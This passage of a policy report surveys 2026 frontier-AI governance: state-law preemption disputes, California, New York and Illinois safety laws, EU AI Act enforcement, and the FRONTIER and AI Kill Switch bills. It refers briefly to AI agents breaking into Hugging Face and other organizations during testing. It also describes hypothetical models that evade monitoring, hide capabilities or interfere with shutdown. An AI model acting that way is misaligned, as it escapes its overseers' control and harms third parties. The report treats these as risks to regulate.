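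The first federal intervention in court came in Colorado. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's original law, relying partly on the Commerce Clause, the constitutional basis for the patchwork argument, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on xAI's side, but its argument was based on equal protection. It objected that the law made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups while exempting discrimination designed to promote diversity. Sacks wrote that models "should not be required to alter truthful output" for the sake of diversity policies, as quoted in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

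No court ruled on these arguments. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that xAI, the department and Colorado jointly asked for a pause because the legislature might change the law, and that a magistrate judge protected companies from penalties in the meantime. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on May 14. The lawsuit may have encouraged the legislature to act, but the law was already in doubt.

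In March, Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) predicted that California's and New York's frontier safety laws would be among the first targets. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the department's next filing for xAI, in August, instead concerned Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. That filing is hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance about consumer protection. Neither case tested whether a state may require precautions against a catastrophe.

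The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, took up its part of the order in July. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the agency reasons that users expect an AI system to pursue the goals they give it, so a company deceives them if it secretly skews the answers to satisfy a state law. A state law that requires such deception would then conflict with federal law, which would override it. The privacy group EPIC (2026) replied that obeying a consumer protection law is not deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws.

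Even if the FTC is right, its theory probably would not apply to most duties to prevent catastrophe. A developer can publish a safety framework or report an incident without misleading anyone. Arnold & Porter thinks state laws on transparency and risk management can arguably coexist with honest disclosure. The proposal also creates a problem for people who worry about political abuse, because federal officials would judge whether a model's answers serve an "ideological" aim. Arnold & Porter expects companies to object that such vague terms give enforcers almost unlimited discretion.

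The threat to broadband money has moved slowly too. The agency that runs BEAD missed its March deadline to say how states could use the program's remaining $21 billion and which states might be ineligible. In September it assigned some of the money to homes and businesses that still lacked service and put off guidance on other uses. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reported that this extra round could take about nine months. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that states were still waiting at the end of the month. A state considering an AI law therefore could not tell how much broadband money the law might cost it.

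Supporters of a single national rule had not obtained one by late November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the main attempts to override state laws were still an order, a framework and a proposed statement.

### What government would do, and what it would leave to others

Under this position, government still helps identify dangers. Security agencies would study frontier models, and CAISI would test those that developers chose to submit. The developer would then decide whether the danger was acceptable. No official could block a model's release in advance, although a court could order a company to stop breaking existing law.

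Courts would also be mainly responsible for holding people to account. Prosecutors would pursue those who misuse AI, and the Justice Department set up a separate task force for this in November, according to Government Executive's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026). State attorneys general can already sue developers without a special AI law. On October 14, eight of them filed coordinated suits accusing OpenAI of breaking general laws against unfair and deceptive practices. They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*.

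Insurers could in principle have a role, because a developer that might face enormous claims would want insurance, and an insurer could require precautions before selling it. However, neither the December order nor the March framework mentions insurers. Developers also have less reason to buy insurance if courts hold them liable less often.

### The objection that liability comes too late

Critics object that a lawsuit after a catastrophe cannot bring back the dead, and that the developer may not have enough money to compensate the survivors. In response, Loesel proposes testing models before release without giving anybody a veto. Developers would give CAISI access to any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks early, so that the government had time to find threats and coordinate a response. This would not need a new law. Anthropic and OpenAI were already taking part, and several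 other leading developers agreed to join in May 2026.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the public that spring supports his argument, since no law required it. But the arrangement works only if every developer with a dangerous model submits it for testing and takes a bad result seriously, and CAISI can't force developers to do either.

Liability can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid it. The White House framework would weaken that incentive. If a terrorist used a model to make a biological weapon, states could not penalize the developer, because the attack would be a third party's unlawful conduct. Cooper and colleagues compare the possible result to the federal law that shields gun manufacturers. If a system escaped its developer's control, however, there might be no third party to blame, and general state law could still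 apply. The framework therefore protects developers most in cases of deliberate misuse, where the evidence of danger is clearer than it is for loss of control.

### Opposition to Trump's control over releases

Several people who hold this position have made the same arguments against the Trump administration. Sacks had urged Trump to reconsider the May draft order. After an earlier report that the White House might review models before release, Loesel called the plan "remarkably similar" to Biden's requirement to share test results, and "arguably more intrusive." He again feared that a later administration would inherit the power and use it politically.

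R Street's Adam Thierer thought this was already happening in June, when the administration made Anthropic withdraw its models less than two weeks after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes him telling Politico that the government's vetting was "not voluntary at all". He objected to "politically unfavored actors" suddenly having to pull models from the global market to satisfy people in the administration. Anthropic was by then in a public dispute with the Pentagon, so it was understandable to suspect a political motive, but such a motive would not show that the models were safe.

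The episode also weakens Loesel's answer about voluntary testing, because developers can no longer be sure they are free to refuse. Protecting companies from that pressure would probably require a statute limiting the president. The March framework asks Congress to stop federal officials from coercing AI companies over content for partisan reasons, but it proposes no limit on ordering a model's withdrawal on security grounds.

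## Laws in force that assign responsibility

A legislature can decide in advance what developers must do, which official enforces it, and what powers that official has. The European Union, three American states, South Korea, Japan and China have adopted rules that do at least part of this, but few of those rules give anyone the power to stop a dangerous model.

### The case for putting duties in law

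A law applies to every developer that meets its definition, including any that would rather not cooperate. In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature gave this as a reason for passing it. The Legislature accepted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient enough to protect the public. A careful company also benefits if its less careful competitors have to do the same work.

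Public rules also protect companies from officials, because a developer can read what the law requires and go to court if an official goes beyond it. California's Attorney General must win a civil case to collect a penalty, and the EU's Court of Justice can review fines.

Some protections are hard to create without legislation. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also lets those staff sue, a right that a president could not create by executive order. An employee who sues over a dismissal, for example, must show that the warning contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

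Supporters also expect duties written into law to outlast the government that introduced them. Biden's reporting requirement did not outlast his administration. SB 53 will still apply after Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed it, leaves office in January 2027.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its fifth chapter covers companies, wherever they are based, that put general-purpose models on the European market. All of them must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

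Companies have further duties if their model poses "systemic risk". The Commission, the EU's executive, presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that number, but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it is similarly capable.

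Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists systemic risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and threats to fundamental rights.

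Article 55 is short, so a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed it, and Meta as the most prominent company that did not. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies, and can expect more requests for information. The code's deadlines for a first report of a serious incident range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

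The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules, and since August 2, 2026 it has been able to compel companies to cooperate. It can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, or if its panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the act or reduce a risk. In the most extreme cases, it can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before imposing such measures, it can negotiate with the company and make the company's promises legally binding.

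The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission imposes these fines itself, which should avoid the uneven enforcement seen under EU privacy law, where 27 sets of national authorities enforce the rules.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the act through the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to as late as December 2027. Christoph noted in May 2026, while negotiations continued, that the text did not change the August date for general-purpose models. The text also gave the AI Office sole authority over AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and over those built into very large online platforms. According to the Commission's August notice,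 the AI Office already enforces the rules for both groups.

The office has few staff for its workload. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit evaluating models had 36 staff. Christoph cites a recommendation by the group Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Even so, the office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*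 (2026), which summarizes reporting by Euronews, the requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three other organizations. The office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

The Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on December 6 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could begin that month.

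These cases may show a serious gap in the law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and a company could argue that this exclusion covers an unreleased model that hacks somebody during a test. But Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its sale and use. If the company's argument succeeded, the Commission could do little about a loss of control before release.

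### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws cover the same companies and use nearly the same definitions. All apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those the developer uses for later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. A smaller company that trains such a model must still report incidents and may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalties for breaking those rules apply only to large developers.

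New York and Illinois also copied California's definition of a catastrophe, including its thresholds for casualties and property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them, without meaningful human oversight;
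- evades the control of its developer or user.

Only California's law is in force. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A large developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own safety framework, according to AGORA's copy of the law. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue.

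New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad duties without being specific enough, and she had already agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed those changes on March 27, 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The original bill would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed that version and substituted one close to California's law, removing the prohibition before any company had to obey it.

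The amended act is still stricter than California's in some ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can make rules and require more reporting. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. Most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini. The duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start a year later. Under the enrolled text, developers have 72 hours to report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The penalties match New York's.

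The annual audit is new among the state laws, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, 2026). The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety, no financial interest in the developer, and access to unredacted documents. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report. New York dropped a similar requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). The center also reports that technology companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied fiercely in Illinois.

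In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement mainly lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The requirement differs from licensing in that neither law allows officials to reject a complete statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid charges.

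### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026 and gives most of the responsibility to the Minister of Science and ICT. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and set up a system for responding to safety incidents. They send the results to the minister, who can investigate suspected violations and order companies to stop or correct them. A company that ignores an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. The minister has more authority than an American state official, but the penalty for ignoring the minister's orders is much smaller.

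Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 places responsibility higher up and gives the government less power. The prime minister heads an AI Strategy Headquarters, which includes every other minister and drafts a national plan. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy but face no penalty if they don't. Voters can tell whom to blame, but the prime minister has no power under the law to make a developer act.

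In China, most of the detailed rules come from regulators. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued rules for generative AI with six other government bodies in 2023. It oversees the security assessments and registration that many public services must complete before launch. Regulators can suspend a service if the company refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. The rules do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the Chinese public, so they would not cover many accidents during testing.

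An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in effect from January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks but sets no detailed duties for frontier developers. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but no general AI law has followed. Chinese law therefore does not specify which body is responsible for preventing a catastrophe.

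### Which officials can stop a model

The table compares the laws on the four tasks of responsibility.

| Law | Finding out about a danger | Deciding whether it is acceptable | Ordering a company to stop | Holding officials accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (these powers since August 2026) | AI Office can demand information and evaluate models; developers report serious incidents | Developer first, but the Commission can overrule it | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | EU courts can review the Commission's decisions |
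| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Developer | No official | Anonymized annual report to the legislature and governor |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports | Developer | No official | Annual report to the governor and legislative leaders from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, audits from 2028) | Emergency management agency and Attorney General receive reports | Developer, with an auditor checking compliance | No official | Published audits; annual report to the legislature and governor from 2029 |
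| South Korea's AI Basic Act (since January 2026) | Minister of Science and ICT receives risk assessments and can investigate | Developer, subject to the minister's review | Minister can order a violation to stop | Minister answers to the president and National Assembly |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act (since 2025) | Government studies harmful cases with companies' cooperation | Developer | No official | Prime minister answers to parliament |
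| China's generative AI rules (since 2023) | Cyberspace Administration reviews assessments and registrations | Cyberspace Administration, for public services | Regulators can withhold registration or suspend a service | Cyberspace Administration answers to the Communist Party leadership |

China comes closest to licensing, because a regulator can block a service before it reaches the public. But the assessments mostly cover content that the government forbids, and a chatbot that avoids sensitive political topics might still help somebody attack a power grid.

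The Commission's power is better suited to catastrophic risk because the Commission can act on a serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk without waiting for an accident. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can also evaluate a model before release. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so officials have to learn of the danger and build a case in time. An order would also apply only to the European market, so a company could keep offering the model elsewhere or using it in its own laboratories in California.

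### Are these only disclosure laws?

Critics say the American state laws require companies to describe their precautions but not to take any. Most of SB 53 fits this description. A large developer must explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it reduces risks and whether it uses outside experts, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of these. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

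The law also requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, which makes its voluntary promises legally binding. If a company promises not to release a model that fails a certain biological test and then releases it anyway, the Attorney General can sue. The developer can still weaken the promise later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law gives developers some reason to promise little, because a company with a vague framework faces less legal risk than one that makes precise commitments.

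Officials must also find out when a company has broken its promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Illinois's audits will partly address this objection from 2028, because an outside auditor will regularly check whether a company follows its own framework. But a company could still pass the audit by following a poor framework.

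The EU's AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, whatever they promise in their own frameworks. The European Commission can inspect a model and find the mitigation inadequate. South Korea's act also requires developers to reduce risks, but the small fine makes that duty easier to ignore.

The state laws also leave a gap in what developers must disclose. Loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers without injuring anybody, as in the Hugging Face incident, might not meet either definition. Its developer might then have no duty to report the break-in, even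 though officials need that kind of warning.

In August 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had disclosed failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI argued that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, power to investigate serious incidents, more information about how companies use models internally, and a government response planned in advance. SB 53 already required some incident reporting, but it gave the office receiving the reports no power to inspect models.

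## Bills that would give a US official power to stop a model

None of the three state laws lets an official stop a dangerous model. When the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to withdraw models in June 2026, it relied on export controls, which Congress created to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands. Several bills in Congress would create a power for this purpose and specify which official holds it, what evidence that official needs, and how a company can appeal. House members introduced two of these bills on July 23, 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

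### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the June draft that would have displaced state laws for three years. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called that draft the Great American AI Act. The draft would have established CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, in law, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. The Institute for Law & AI said CAISI would also have run a system of outside auditors, who would regularly judge whether AI companies were doing enough to reduce risks.

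The draft had opponents in both parties. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

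Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the sections on frontier models. They narrowed the preemption of state laws, tightened the rules on audits and incident reports, and introduced the result as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two more Republicans and two more Democrats as sponsors.

### Which companies the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Each tier has all the duties of the one below it.

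- A **frontier developer** has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
- A **large frontier developer** has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and regularly summarize for the government the risks from models it uses internally.
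- A **very large frontier developer** has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. It must also hire an independent verification organization, a private body with a government license.

As in Illinois, the auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework. The verifier judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. However, a company that spent billions on research but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier and need neither an auditor nor a verifier.

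A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, license the verifiers and receive incident reports. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without a Senate vote. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but could not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

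The bill defines catastrophic risk using the same thresholds as California's law: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It covers nearly the same kinds of incident but, unlike California's law, also counts a model's help with cyber weapons.

The bill also treats any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. It would probably require a developer to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, while the state laws might not. But the bill does not define loss of control, so the Under Secretary might have to clarify when an agent's misbehavior is serious enough to count.

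Verifiers would judge a company's precautions by whether the expected benefits of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under that test, a model that might cure diseases could pass with a higher chance of catastrophe than one that writes advertisements. The bill gives no method for comparing benefits with risk, and each verifier would propose its own when it applied for a license.

The developer chooses and hires its verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary must also revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. But the bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over deaths or serious injuries caused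 by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

### From a verifier's warning to an emergency order

Suppose a very large developer uses an unreleased model to write software. The developer's verifier finds that the model has learned to evade monitoring and could soon shut down much of a power grid. The verifier must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours of reaching that conclusion. The Secretary may then issue an emergency order but does not have to.

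The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger required immediate action. The order could stop all work on the model or restrict only part of it. For example, it could still let the company test the model on computers with no outside connection.

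The table counts days from the moment the company receives the order, which is also when it takes effect.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order |
| 3 | Last day for the Secretary to send Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the company to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the company asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
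| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A company can speed this up by requesting a hearing early. If the Secretary receives the request on day 1, the decision is due by day 31, and the provisional order expires seven days after the decision unless a final order has replaced it.

To issue a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding with facts and reasons. If the Secretary has published relevant testing methods, the finding must include a technical assessment that uses them. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, with a new finding each time. The Secretary must lift the order if the danger passes, and must respond within 14 days if a company asks to have it lifted.

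At the hearing, the Secretary must give the company the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. But the Secretary can choose the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order would judge whether it was justified.

A company could not challenge a provisional order in court, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary issued a final one. The federal district court in Washington, D.C. would then hear the case and could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Filing a lawsuit would not suspend the order. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the company might lose 45 days of business and never get a court to examine the evidence. The bill limits this risk by prohibiting a second provisional order on substantially the same facts.

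Congress would also receive notice within seven days of an order ending, and a report on the use of the power at least every six months. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones, so voters might learn about a shutdown under a provisional order only from the company.

### What ten days of defiance would cost

A company that violates an emergency order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If it kept running the model for ten days, it could face a penalty of up to $100 million, or $200 million if a court found two violations each day, such as selling access to the model and using it internally.

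A developer that only just qualifies as very large has revenue of just over $5 billion in three years, or about $4.6 million a day, so the daily fine could be more than twice its daily revenue. If Christoph is right that 3% of Alphabet's annual turnover exceeds €9 billion, Alphabet takes in more than €800 million a day, and a $10 million fine would be roughly 1% of that.

Executives would have more reason to worry about criminal charges, since anyone who willfully violates an order or directs a violation could go to prison for up to ten years. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, and the court would have to do so if the company had violated it or was about to.

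### How far the Secretary's power would reach

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Because "present" describes the risk, the Secretary could argue that a model qualifies today even if the disaster it might cause is years away. A company would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless. Courts would have to decide whether the bill grants a narrow emergency power or a general power to suspend dangerous models.

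The bill would also bar any federal official, including the president, from limiting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the process it sets out. An administration could no longer avoid the bill's hearing, deadlines and court review by using export controls instead. This partly answers Adam Thierer's complaint that officials could pressure politically unpopular companies into withdrawing models. An official who disliked a company could still issue an order, but would have to give reasons and eventually defend them.

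### Reactions to the July bill

Many policy groups welcomed the FRONTIER Act, including some that usually want less regulation. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised it for focusing on the few companies building the most advanced models and leaving the rest of the industry alone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", although he saw flaws. Both comments appear in *What They’re Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

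The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, quoted there too, wanted state laws to stay in force until federal replacements were ready. The July bill does not provide for this. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The bill sets no delay for that ban, but it would give large developers a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, so they might have no legal duty to publish one for much of that year.

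*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, criticizes the sponsors for dropping the June draft's whistleblower protections. The new bill lets members of the public report incidents confidentially. An employee could use that channel, but the bill would not protect them from being fired. SB 53 protects some safety staff, and its protections might survive preemption because employment is not among the subjects states would be barred from regulating.

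On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders with minimum demands for any federal law. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent auditors to examine every advanced model, and states to keep the right to go further. The July bill did not meet the last demand. Its minimum requirements for safety frameworks also let companies choose their own risk thresholds.

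The letter came as senators were drafting their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

Anthropic privately offered lawmakers a narrower alternative, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of casualties or damage above the FRONTIER Act's thresholds. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety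 first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under existing law. The Trump administration had already stopped Anthropic's models without meeting such a test.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make companies maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down, because a shutdown order achieves little if the company has no reliable way to carry it out.

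The bill lets the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, order a shutdown. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate, so the Secretary might suspend certain accounts before shutting down a whole system.

Homeland Security could act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, whereas Commerce could act on a risk under the FRONTIER Act. A covered incident includes unintended behavior by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also includes some warning signs, such as a model interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding a capability from its monitors, or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. Homeland Security could not act just because a model was capable of helping an attacker.

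That limit may exclude the sponsors' own examples. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the OpenAI break-in and to the hacking abilities of the models that Anthropic had to withdraw. Those abilities are not a covered incident. The break-in might not be one either, because the agents were being evaluated and the bill excludes incidents in "structured testing". The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents entered another company's systems.

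The bill covers companies that offer expensive AI systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year, so it would not cover a company that kept all its models for its own use. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would cover such a company, because it applies to development and internal use as well as sales.

A company would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider an order, which would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. That would get it to court sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but the order would have no expiration date. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

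Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network support the bill. Mark Beall, the AI Policy Network's president, argues that reliable controls would help developers sell AI agents for more sensitive work. People who want the government to play a small role have reason to object to an order with no time limit, especially after the dispute over Anthropic's models.

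### Trahan's revisions and the SAFE AI Act

On November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won control of the next Congress, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, Targeted News Service reported. Under the revised bill, a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary would run the program, officials could issue corrective orders, and federal rules would become a minimum that states could exceed.

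Senate confirmation would let senators question a nominee in public before that person gained power over AI companies. It could also leave the post empty if the Senate delayed a vote. Corrective orders would address a weakness in the July bill, which requires a developer to respond to its verifier's recommendations but does not expressly require it to adopt them. A developer could therefore decline to fix a serious problem, and Commerce might have no effective response until the danger became imminent.

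Allowing stricter state laws meets one of the main demands in the September letter but removes the feature that companies seeking one national rule wanted most. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill by December 4, though Trahan was still talking with him.

Also on November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and create emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy says it leaves room for Utah to set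 its own safeguards, so opposition to preempting state laws has helped bring in a Republican.

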